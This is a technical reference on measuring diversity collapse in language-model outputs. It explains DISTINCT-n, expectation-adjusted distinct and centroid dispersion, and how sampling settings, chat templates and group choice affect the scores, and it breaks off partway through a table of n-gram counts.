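# Measuring diversity collapse in language-model outputs with DISTINCT-n and centroid dispersion

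## What diversity collapse is and why two kinds of measure are used

Diversity collapse is the narrowing of a language model's answers to an open question until most of them are versions of the same few. Each answer can be fine on its own, but the problem shows when somebody gives a model the same request many times. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each write a metaphor about time 50 times, and the largest cluster of answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gave 15 newer models nearly the same request and found the river metaphor in 80.5% of 750 answers. A typical answer, from a small model that Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained for their experiments in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, begins "Time is a river that flows through us, carrying pieces of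 our past".

Fiction has similar cases. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is named after a lighthouse keeper called Elias, a stock character in model-written stories. In one sample, he has kept the light for forty years in an obsidian tower at the edge of the world.

### Terms

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and an output is the text the model returns. Both consist of tokens, which are words and word fragments that the model processes one by one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs.

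Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which a model's next token is drawn. Suppose a model at temperature 1 continues "Time is a" with "river" 80% of the time and "thief" 20% of the time. The share for "river" rises to about 94% at temperature 0.5 and drops to about 67% at temperature 2. Many studies also set top-p, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. These settings keep most of the model's randomness, so the river metaphors did not come from a sampler that always picks the most likely token.

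A group is the set of outputs being measured for variety, such as fifty answers by one model to one prompt. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If each word counts as one token, "time is a river" contains three bigrams (2-grams): "time is", "is a" and "a river". An embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers or more, that represents a text. A separately trained model called an encoder assigns these vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

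A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have tuned further, using demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), comparisons between better and worse answers, or rewards. Chat assistants are post-trained. Many researchers blame post-training for the loss of variety, though Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training mostly brings out preferences already present in the base model.

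### Three meanings of "collapse"

In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, a value around which outcomes cluster. Mode collapse in a language model means that its outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers. Researchers roughly agree on this definition but differ over what to compare the model with. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* treats mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence together with a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. For that definition, the natural comparison is with the base model.

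Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the people it is supposed to represent. For each, they compute the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, then divide the model's chance by the human one. They call a ratio above 1 mode collapse and a ratio below 1 over-dispersion. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Before any further training, three of the four small models they tested on survey questions had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while on programming problems the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Human answers are probably the better yardstick for most purposes, but for most prompts nobody has collected them.

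The term comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to tell them from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) described a common failure in which the generator ends up always producing the same output. All its outputs move toward whichever image the discriminator currently rates most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves to another one without ever producing a varied set. Language models are not normally trained against a discriminator, and their collapse is seldom so complete. The wording usually varies, and a minority of answers still differ in content.

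Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) was an early discussion of the problem in a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its original title attributed the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. The author later added a correction, citing reports from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then found more mode collapse in this model, which OpenAI had tuned on examples, than in models trained with RLHF. The correction invalidated the explanation but not the observations of the model's behavior. Diversity scores have a similar limit, since a low score does not identify the cause.

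Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use "model collapse" for what happens along a chain of models, each trained on text that its predecessor generated. This differs from mode collapse, which can occur in a single model trained once on text written by people. In model collapse, rare content disappears first. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance is missing from a sample of a thousand about 37% of the time, and if it is missing, the next model has no example to learn it from. These losses accumulate over generations until the distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variance. In their language experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on the previous generation's output. Performance degraded, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original human data in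 each round.

### Why a score for each output misses it

Scoring outputs one at a time cannot measure variety, however good the judge, because variety is a property of the group. If a judge gives each of fifty river metaphors 8 out of 10, the average is 8. It would also be 8 for fifty equally good metaphors that all differ from one another.

Salimans and colleagues ran into the same problem during training. Their discriminator examined one image at a time, so its feedback could not push the generator to make images that differed from one another. They changed the discriminator so that it also received information about how close each image was to the others in its batch.

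Diversity collapse can be mistaken for success during language-model training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the typical pattern in reinforcement learning, where the reward climbs and individual outputs score highly, but the standard measurements don't cover the spread of outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report an example from the open Olmo 3 models. On creative-writing prompts, stories from two post-trained versions beat the base model's in more than 97% of pairwise comparisons, but over the same training the diversity of sixteen stories written to one prompt fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6.

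Some automatic scores improve as diversity collapses. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a text is to another language model, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that this score tends to improve as repetition gets worse. LLM judges and human raters who see one sample at a time cannot penalize repetition across samples. In that paper's benchmark, one generator had the highest word-level entropy, meaning that it used a wide vocabulary very evenly, although its outputs had collapsed completely into one another. High word-level entropy therefore does not show that outputs differ, since copies of a text with a varied vocabulary have that same vocabulary.

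The remedy is to judge outputs as a group as well as individually. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) uses a judge that sees several outputs together, grades each for quality, and sorts the valid ones into kinds. Eight valid outputs receive a diversity score of 0 if they are all of one kind and 10 if they are all of different kinds. Four valid outputs of different kinds plus four broken ones receive only 3.33, so a generator cannot raise its diversity score by producing broken outputs. Quality is scored separately, so a group of good but similar texts receives a high quality score and a low diversity score.

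### Wording and meaning

Such a judge is slow and has its own biases, so most studies rely on measures they can compute. This reference covers two of them. DISTINCT-n measures repeated wording. It is the number of distinct n-grams in a group of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams, so a group that reuses the same phrases gets a low value. Centroid dispersion measures how much the outputs vary in meaning. It averages the embeddings of all the outputs to get a centroid, then measures how far the embeddings lie from it.

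Two kinds of measure are needed because wording and meaning do not always vary together. Tevet and Berant (2020) showed this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowdworkers for several replies to the same line, with instructions to vary the wording every time but the content only in some sets. For a question about what the speaker had missed in the first 20 minutes, a set with similar content contained "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which share almost no phrases but make the same point. A set with varied content ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" Across 200 sets, human ratings separated the two types, but DISTINCT-n did not. Embedding-based and other neural measures did better than n-gram counts, though still clearly worse than people.

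Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, found the same weakness with newer models. One of their examples compares four near-paraphrases about a couple walking a dog in the park with four sentences that describe somewhat different situations. A measure of n-gram overlap rated the paraphrases as more varied (0.593 against 0.486), while an embedding-based measure rated them as less varied. They also found that wording measures gave high scores to nonsense.

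DISTINCT-n is still useful because it needs no encoder and anyone can trace a low value back to the phrases that caused it. It also catches literal repetition, as when Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth and two models returned the identical line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Embeddings have their own problems. For example, answers to one prompt lie fairly close together simply because they share a topic. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports a rank correlation with human annotations of 0.81 for embedding-based measures and 0.67 for vocabulary-based ones, so the vocabulary measures are weaker but still informative. An LLM judge given the kind of variety each task called for reached 0.93.

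A model's outputs can vary in wording while repeating the same idea. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in Olmo 3, where variety of wording held steady or rose after post-training while variety of meaning fell. If they had used only DISTINCT-n, they would have concluded that no diversity had been lost.

### Where variety matters, and where it does not

The harm from diversity collapse is most obvious in creative work. A writer who asks for ten story openings and gets ten similar ones about Elias has little to choose from. Diversity is also lost across users, who each see one decent answer and cannot tell that everyone else received it too. Skobelev and colleagues review studies in which people using AI wrote more similar stories and brainstormed more similar ideas.

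Researchers who use models as simulated survey respondents also need variety, because people in a real population disagree. Simulated respondents can reproduce the average answer and still suppress the differences between individuals and groups, which are often what the survey was meant to measure. Developers who use one model to write training data for another face a related risk, since fifty thousand generated examples may contain only a few hundred ideas for the second model to learn from.

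Diversity also matters for methods that draw many samples in the hope that one is right. A programmer can have a model write sixteen solutions, run the tests, and keep whichever passes. If all sixteen contain the same mistake, generating the last fifteen wasted computation. Karouzos and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model answered correctly on 56% of single attempts, against 93% for a post-trained version that reasons before it answers. Allowing sixteen attempts per problem nearly closed this gap, with all the models finding at least one correct answer on 94% to 97% of the problems.

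The same figures show that a fall in variety can be an improvement, because much of the base model's variety on those problems consisted of wrong answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counts diversity only to the extent that it widens the range of valid, useful outputs. When a question has one right answer, answers should vary little in meaning. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the capital of France as an example, and adds that a model should also follow safety rules consistently, however a user phrases the request. Fair representation, by contrast, requires variety, because a model that always describes the majority group leaves out everyone else.

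Many real questions need answers that are consistent in some respects and varied in others. Dhingra's example is a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and dosage limits should be the same in every answer, but the range of treatments should be wide. A single diversity score for a group of such answers combines variation in the facts and limits with variation in the treatments.

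## Choosing the group and drawing the samples

A diversity score means nothing until somebody decides which outputs belong to the group. There are three usual choices:

- **One model, one prompt.** Fifty answers to the same request show how much choice a writer gets by asking again.
- **One model, many prompts.** Answers to different requests show whether a model carries the same habits everywhere, such as Elias the lighthouse keeper.
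- **Many models, one prompt.** Answers from several models show whether a user would gain anything by switching assistants.

A model can look repetitive under the first choice and varied under the second. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended work. The interviewees wanted to know how varied the outputs for one input were, and whether the differences they saw after editing a prompt were real or noise.

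### Alpha, beta and gamma

Ecologists have a standard way to separate these questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues apply to language models. In their example, two forests have the same number of trees and the same 50 species. In the first forest, every small plot contains all 50 species. In the second, each plot contains a single species, which changes from plot to plot. Counting species across the whole forest gives 50 for both. Alpha diversity is the average variety within a plot, beta diversity is the difference between plots, and gamma diversity is the variety of the whole forest.

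In their study, each plot is one model's 50 answers to a prompt. Alpha is the centroid dispersion of each model's answers, averaged over 15 models. Beta is the spread of the 15 models' centroids around their common average. Gamma is the dispersion of all 750 answers taken together. When every model contributes the same number of answers, alpha and beta add up exactly to gamma, because variances add. Over twelve metaphor topics, alpha was 0.191 and gamma 0.341, which leaves 0.150 for beta. Someone who saw only the pooled 0.341 would overestimate the variety within a typical model by almost 80%. (The beta in their charts is 0.184, because there they first rescale each centroid to unit length. That version doesn't add up with alpha to gamma.)

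The split distinguishes four cases. If alpha and beta are both low, each model repeats itself and all the models repeat the same things, which is the "hivemind" claim. If alpha is high and beta is low, each model gives varied outputs but the models all span a similar range, so asking a second model adds little. If alpha is low and beta is high, each model repeats its own answer, and a user can get variety by asking several models. If both are high, outputs vary both within and between models. A moderate gamma is consistent with either of the mixed cases, which need different remedies.

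### The error of pooling over prompts

A prompt can also serve as a plot. A common error is to pool one model's answers to many prompts and report the diversity of the pool (gamma) as if it were the diversity of answers to a single prompt (alpha).

Suppose a model has one fixed answer to each of 50 unrelated prompts and repeats it word for word every time. Its dispersion within each prompt is 0. On unit-length embeddings, centroid dispersion equals one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs, including each output's pair with itself. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median cosine of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. In the pooled group, one fiftieth of the pairs are identical answers with a cosine of 1, and the rest have a cosine of about 0.11:

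1 − (1 + 49 × 0.11) / 50 = 0.87

A completely collapsed model therefore scores 0.87, more than four times the 0.191 that real models averaged within a prompt. All of this spread is beta and comes from the choice of prompts. If the model began to give varied answers, with an average cosine of 0.7 within each prompt, the pooled score would barely rise, from 0.872 to 0.878.

DISTINCT-n has the same weakness, since new topics bring new words. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave models prefixes of three to five tokens and collected one short continuation for each. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a prefix gets the same continuation every time. Yet across 20,000 samples from the OLMo model, the greedy continuations had a DISTINCT-n of 0.276 on bigrams, compared with 0.516 for top-p sampling, 0.558 for unrestricted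 sampling and 0.709 for the training text. The ranking is sensible, but greedy decoding scores well above zero despite producing no variety within a prompt. Wu and Farnia treat these scores as supporting evidence because DISTINCT-n ignores the prefix. Their main measure is the joint entropy of prefixes and continuations minus the entropy of the prefixes.

The simplest safeguard is to compute the measure for each prompt separately and then average over prompts, as Karouzos and colleagues did. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) also calculates its main diversity scores per prompt, but it pools all prompts for two measures that compare model stories with human ones, because those measures need more text than one prompt supplies.

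### How many samples to draw

Reif and colleagues interviewed researchers who often drew five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model, though the number they felt they needed ranged from a handful to hundreds. Ten outputs are too few to show most of the rare answers. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each output is missing from ten outputs about 60% of the time, and from fifty about 8% of the time.

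The number of samples also affects both scores. Centroid dispersion is about 10% below the mean pairwise distance for ten outputs and 2% below it for fifty, because it includes each output's zero distance from itself. DISTINCT-n tends to fall as the group grows, because later outputs reuse phrases from earlier ones. Groups should therefore be the same size when their scores are compared.

Counts of different ideas are even more sensitive to sample size. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), each model answered the same open question 1,000 times. When the task was to name a possible application of language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most distinct applications. But a small Mistral model came first when the researchers estimated how many more each model would produce with further sampling, so 1,000 samples were not enough to establish which model had the widest range.

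### Temperature and top-p

Raising the temperature usually increases measured variety, but often by less than people expect. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 990 ideas from people with 990 from GPT-4o at temperature 1.0 and another 990 at 1.5. The people's ideas fell into 28 categories, and the model's fell into 22 at temperature 1.0 and 23 at 1.5. The people's ideas covered 209 combinations of categories, compared with 89 for the model at 1.0 and 97 at 1.5. At 2.0 the model's text was often too garbled to categorize. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar limit for Llama 3.1 8B. A version trained for diversity wrote more varied stories at temperature 0.8 than the comparison model did at 1.2. Higher temperatures slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone, but hardly changed the variety of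 genres.

Temperature may affect wording more than meaning. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), raising a Qwen model's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), a length-corrected version of DISTINCT-n, by 17% on bigrams, but increased the variance of the embeddings by less than 1%. This is weak evidence by itself, because pooling over prompts would also make the change in embedding variance look small.

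Top-p can remove an alternative altogether. If "river" has 92% of the probability at some step, a top-p of 0.9 leaves it as the only option. Studies that use different top-p values are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same temperature.

Matching the settings is not always possible. Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together, so Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for its models. Some reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, have no temperature setting. Matching can also bias the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. This probably made the base model look less varied than it is in normal use and understated the loss of diversity from post-training.

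### The chat template

Chat models receive a user's request inside a chat template, a fixed set of special markers and role labels that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five post-trained models the same requests with the full template and as bare text, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The models came from the Llama, Tulu, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, and none had more than 8 billion parameters.

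Six of their nine tasks had many prompts. For each of these, they drew 512 prompts, generated ten answers to each, and averaged the mean pairwise distance over prompts. The table shows how much that distance changed when the template was present, for the models with the largest and smallest decreases.

| Task | Largest fall | Smallest fall |
|---|---|---|
| CommonGen (sentences from given concepts) | −23% | +7% (a rise) |
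| ELI5 (explanations) | −50% | −17% |
| Natural Questions (answers to questions) | −48% | −10% |
| WritingPrompts (stories from a premise) | −27% | −15% |
| ROCStory (story completion) | −55% | −29% |
| Story Cloze (story completion) | −52% | −22% |

The template lowered variety in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception, Llama on CommonGen, may be a copying mistake, because its template score (0.2884) is identical to Mistral's in the same column.

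For the remaining three tasks, Yun and colleagues generated 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations from a single request. GPT-4o assigned each output a label, such as its topic, and they calculated the entropy of the labels, which was lower with the template in 12 of 15 comparisons. In one example, headlines from the bare request covered sports, health and politics, while those from the templated request were overwhelmingly about science. The sizes of the entropy differences are hard to interpret, because the published formula cannot give a value above 1 and some reported values are above 4. For the news items, they also calculated DISTINCT-n on bigrams, which was 9% to 26% lower with the template in all five models.

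They then tested altered versions of the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered little variety. Keeping only the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped more, but the request alone still gave the most varied outputs. Raising the temperature also had less effect when the template was present. They attribute this to models learning during post-training to associate the dialogue format with a narrow way of answering. Their fine-tuning results support this explanation. On all six many-prompt tasks, a small Llama model fine-tuned without any template gave more varied answers than one tuned and prompted with it.

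Some of the variety in outputs sampled without a template may be worthless. A small Llama model tuned on the template solved 39% of school mathematics problems with it and 24% without it, though it did better at coding without it. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, sampled 16 models without templates, using openings with no topic, such as "Actually,". The share of outputs that broke down into a repeated phrase ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Such failures may be rarer with real requests, which give a model more context.

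Peeperkorn and colleagues dealt with this problem by supplying the first 20 tokens of a human story, which kept models on task with or without a template. They drew 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts from five model families. The post-trained models were less varied than their base models even without the template, and adding it typically reduced variety further. This is better evidence that the effect is real, and it shows that the template accounts for only part of the loss. Testing the chat model both with and without its template separates the effect of post-training from that of the template, which a study can't do if it only compares a base model on plain text with a chat model in its template.

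### System prompts, reasoning traces and length

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's request. Yun and colleagues' full template for Qwen included one describing the model as a helpful assistant, so their Qwen result combines the effects of the template and the instruction. Companies may also add hidden instructions to models they offer over the internet, so Kwon and Zou used only openly available models.

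Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. If the trace stays in the text, it can supply most of the n-grams and much of the encoder's input, even when every trace leads to the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces and measured only the final answers, so their scores don't show how varied the reasoning was. They also made the models skip the reasoning by prefilling an empty trace. Accuracy fell, but the answers became no more varied on most tasks and only slightly more varied in story writing.

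Longer texts repeat more n-grams, which lowers DISTINCT-n unless the measure corrects for length. Limiting length can also distort the comparison. Peeperkorn and colleagues stopped each story at 500 tokens, so two stories that diverged only after that point would have counted as similar.

Some outputs contain several answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 responses listed more than one. When every metaphor is counted, the pool is as varied as a set of about 6.2 equally common comparisons. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the figure is under 1.9. Only five of the fifteen models wrote lists, so whether a list counts as one answer or several can change which models look varied.

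## Computing DISTINCT-n

### Origin in chatbot research

DISTINCT-n comes from research on chatbots that kept answering "I don't know". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks on 23 million snippets of Twitter conversation and, separately, on film subtitles. Their baseline system chose the reply that was most probable given the message, and a vague reply is fairly probable after almost any message. With the subtitle data, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training text contained "I don't know".

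They tried two other ways of choosing a reply. One subtracted a penalty for replies that were probable whatever the message. The other took the baseline's candidate replies and favored those from which a second model could best predict the message. To show that the replies became more varied, they counted the different words and the different bigrams across all replies, and divided each count by the total number of words generated. Their results for Twitter messages were:

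| System | DISTINCT-1 | DISTINCT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Penalty for generic replies | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Candidates rescored by message | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Older phrase-based translation system | 0.098 | 0.351 |

On the subtitle data, the penalty raised DISTINCT-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066.

The original measure pooled replies across prompts, using one reply to each of about 2,000 different messages. This was appropriate because the complaint was that different messages got the same reply.

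The older translation system scored highest, but human judges preferred the rescored replies. Li and colleagues also tried adding an existing technique that penalizes overlapping words. They found that it changed the wording but not the meaning, replacing "I don't know" with "I haven't a clue".

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the same request four times, giving "time is a river" three times and "time is a thief" once. Each answer has four words and three bigrams, so there are 16 words and 12 bigrams in total. Only four of the bigrams are distinct: "time is", "is a", "a river" and "a thief".

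DISTINCT-2 = 4 / 12 = 0.33

Li and colleagues' original definition divides by words instead, which gives 4/16 = 0.25. The two versions have different maximums. Four answers of four words contain at most 12 different bigrams, so their score under the original definition is at most 0.75. The limit is 0.9 for ten-word answers and 0.995 for 200-word answers, so the choice of definition matters mainly for short outputs.

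The EAD paper's first author shared code for a third version on Hugging Face (the paper is discussed below). This version places a start marker before each answer and counts the marker plus the first word as a bigram. The example then has 5 different bigrams out of 16, or 0.31. Recent papers such as *Look It Up* (2026) and *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) divide by the number of n-grams, which is the easiest version to interpret because its maximum is always 1.

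DISTINCT-n captures repetition between answers only if the answers are pooled before counting. In the example, computing DISTINCT-2 for each answer separately and then averaging gives 1.0, because no answer repeats a bigram within itself, even though the answers share bigrams with each other. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* pools the ten outputs for each prompt before counting. *Look It Up* instead plots scores for single texts. It reports that adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize a model's text, made the wording more varied, but this finding concerns only repetition within each text.

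Computing both the pooled and per-answer scores is useful. A low pooled score with a high per-answer score means the answers repeat one another. If both are low, at least some answers are also repeating themselves, as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

The lowest possible score depends on group size. If a model repeats one answer k times, and the answer contains no repeated bigram, DISTINCT-2 is 1/k. Complete collapse therefore scores 0.10 in a group of ten and 0.02 in a group of fifty.

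**DISTINCT-n ignores how often each phrase appears.** If the model had written "river" twice and "thief" twice, the group would still contain four different bigrams out of 12. Fifty answers split 49 to 1 get the same score as fifty split 25 to 25, which is 4/150 or 0.027. This is a serious limitation for detecting mode collapse, which is largely a matter of how unevenly the answers are spread. Researchers who study vocabulary treat evenness as a separate property. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) lists it alongside the length of a text and its number of unique words. A simple supplement is the share of the group taken by the most common answer or phrase.

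**New wording counts as variety even if the idea is old.** Consider these four answers:

- time is a river
- hours flow like water
- each moment drifts downstream
- our days run seaward

They share no bigram, so DISTINCT-2 is 12/12 = 1.0, the highest possible score, for a group that contains one idea.

### Why longer outputs score lower

Li and colleagues divided by the number of words so that long replies would not score higher simply for being long. This overcorrects, so long replies tend to score lower. As a text gets longer, each new word is more likely to be a repeat, so the number of different words grows more slowly than the total number of words.

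Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists had noticed this problem by the 1940s. The psychologists were studying children with communication disorders using the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which is the same as DISTINCT-1. The ratio fell as a child said more.

DISTINCT-1 falls as a text gets longer, even if the writer chooses words in the same way throughout. For example, if a writer picks every word at random from 1,000 equally likely words, a text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, a ratio of 0.95. A text of 2,000 words will contain about 865, a ratio of 0.43.

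Length differences of this kind are common. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model responses averaged 243 words and human ones 79. Length also varies with the prompt. In *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) had seven models write video scripts under different numbers of formatting instructions. Average script length for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from roughly 200 to 400 words across these prompts, and the type-token ratio was highest where the scripts were shortest. Someone comparing the ratios might conclude that giving four instructions makes a model more creative, even though the instructions mostly shorten its scripts.

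### Expectation-adjusted distinct

Liu and colleagues proposed dividing U, the number of different words observed in a group, by the number expected for a group of that length. Let V be the number of words in the vocabulary and T the number of words in the group.

1. If every word in the vocabulary is equally likely, the chance that one draw misses a particular word is (V − 1)/V.
2. The chance that all T draws miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^T.
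3. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T.
4. Adding this up over all V words gives the expected number of different words, V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T).

The corrected score is the observed number divided by the expected one:

EAD = U / (V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

For the imaginary writer with a 1,000-word vocabulary, the expected number of distinct words is 95 at length 100 and 865 at length 2,000, so EAD averages 1 at both lengths. The correction has almost no effect on very small sets. With a vocabulary of 30,522, 12 draws should contain 11.998 distinct items on average, and dividing by that is practically the same as dividing by 12.

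#### How well it was tested

Liu and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences, all the same length within a set. As the sentences got longer, DISTINCT-1 fell sharply while EAD stayed about level, both for words drawn from an artificial distribution and for film subtitles. The artificial test is weak evidence because its distribution (a Poisson distribution whose mean is spread evenly over the vocabulary) is almost uniform, and EAD is exactly right for uniform draws by construction.

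They then compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. The ratings covered groups of 15 replies, and the scores used single words only.

| Correlation with human ratings | DISTINCT-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogues, Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Everyday dialogues, Spearman (ranks) | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Film subtitles, Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Film subtitles, Spearman (ranks) | 0.62 | 0.65 |

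EAD did better in every comparison, but three of the four gains are tiny, and ten systems are too few to tell gains of that size from chance. Every system's average reply length was between 8 and 12 words, so the data hardly tested a correction for length. The instructions also told raters that new words are harder to add in a longer sentence and that they should judge whether a sentence was diverse "at its length". Raters who followed these instructions would favor a length-corrected score over an uncorrected one.

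#### The assumption of equally likely words

Word frequencies in real text are far from uniform. A few words, such as "the" and "of", are very common, and most are rare. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption of uniform draws is idealized, but they hoped the expected count under it would be roughly proportional to the expected count in real text, so that the error would cancel out in comparisons.

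We can check this with a more realistic writer, whose word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under this standard approximation, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the first. The table gives the expected scores when this writer draws each word independently from a vocabulary of 30,522.

| Words in the group | DISTINCT-1 | EAD |
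|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 30,000 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The writer is the same in every row, so a score free of length bias would not change. EAD falls by more than a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 words, stays nearly flat up to 30,000, and then rises. A set of 2,000 sentences of five to fifteen words each contains 10,000 to 30,000 words, where EAD is nearly flat, which may partly explain why it looked stable on real text. Studies of mode collapse often use smaller groups. Fifty answers contain 1,000 words at 20 words each and 10,000 at 200 words each, and between those two sizes EAD keeps most of the bias it was designed to remove.

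Liu and colleagues themselves found that EAD declined with length on Twitter data, and they advise checking how it behaves on the relevant kind of text before relying on it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAD a "length-independent measure", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

#### Choosing V, and what to do with bigrams

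EAD also depends on the vocabulary size, V, especially for large groups. Liu and colleagues recommend a V of 30,522, the vocabulary size of an older language model called BERT. Raising V to 150,000, which is closer to the vocabularies of many current models, lowers EAD by 12% for 10,000 words and by 60% for 100,000 words. Their claim that V makes little difference above about 30,000 is therefore roughly true only for small groups. Comparing two models with different tokenizers requires a common V, or the one with the larger vocabulary will look less varied.

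There is no agreed formula for computing EAD on bigrams. The code on Hugging Face computes EAD for single words only. Karouzos and colleagues use the tokenizer's vocabulary size for every n from 1 to 5, then average the five scores. But a vocabulary of 30,522 allows more than 900 million bigrams. If all the bigrams in a group are different, this version of EAD is 1.02 for a group of 1,000 bigrams and 1.17 for a group of 10,000, so it favors longer outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cap values at 1, which limits the error but also hides differences among highly varied groups. A rise in this version of EAD after post-training could partly reflect longer answers.

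*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* instead uses the number of possible n-grams, which is V² for bigrams. That number is so large that the expected distinct count for 10,000 bigrams is 9,999.95. EAD is then practically the same as DISTINCT-2 and keeps its length bias, whereas the other choice of V reverses that bias for bigrams.

### Tokenization, case and the choice of n

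Small decisions in preparing the text can change the score more than a real difference between models does. For example, if a program splits the answers "Time is a river." and "time is a river" at spaces and changes nothing else, it counts "Time is" and "time is" as different bigrams, and does the same with "a river." and "a river". Five of the six bigrams are then distinct, so DISTINCT-2 is 0.83. If the program first lowercases the text and removes punctuation, DISTINCT-2 is 0.5, which is correct for two copies of one sentence.

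Studies prepare text differently before counting n-grams. *Look It Up* splits text at word boundaries, and Deshpande and colleagues split it at spaces. The Hugging Face code separates punctuation from words and does not lower-case the text. Other studies use the model's own tokenizer, which splits rare words into fragments. Each time such a word recurs, its fragments form the same bigram again, so a text with many rare names can look more repetitive than it would if each name were one token. When models use different tokenizers, it is safer to compare them using one shared word-level tokenizer.

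Errors in the text also raise the score. A misspelled or invented word counts as a new word and usually creates two new bigrams. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), which computes DISTINCT-n over its full set of samples, includes examples from small text generators with invented words such as "japanepic" and "parathislatic". Text in the wrong language has the same effect, so *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) counts an n-gram as distinct only if it consists of words in the target language, but keeps all n-grams in the denominator. A model that switches to English therefore scores lower. A dictionary check would similarly exclude invented words, but it would also penalize legitimate names.

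The choice of n determines what kind of repetition the score picks up. In the example with three rivers and one thief, the scores are:

| n | Different n-grams | All n-grams | DISTINCT-n |
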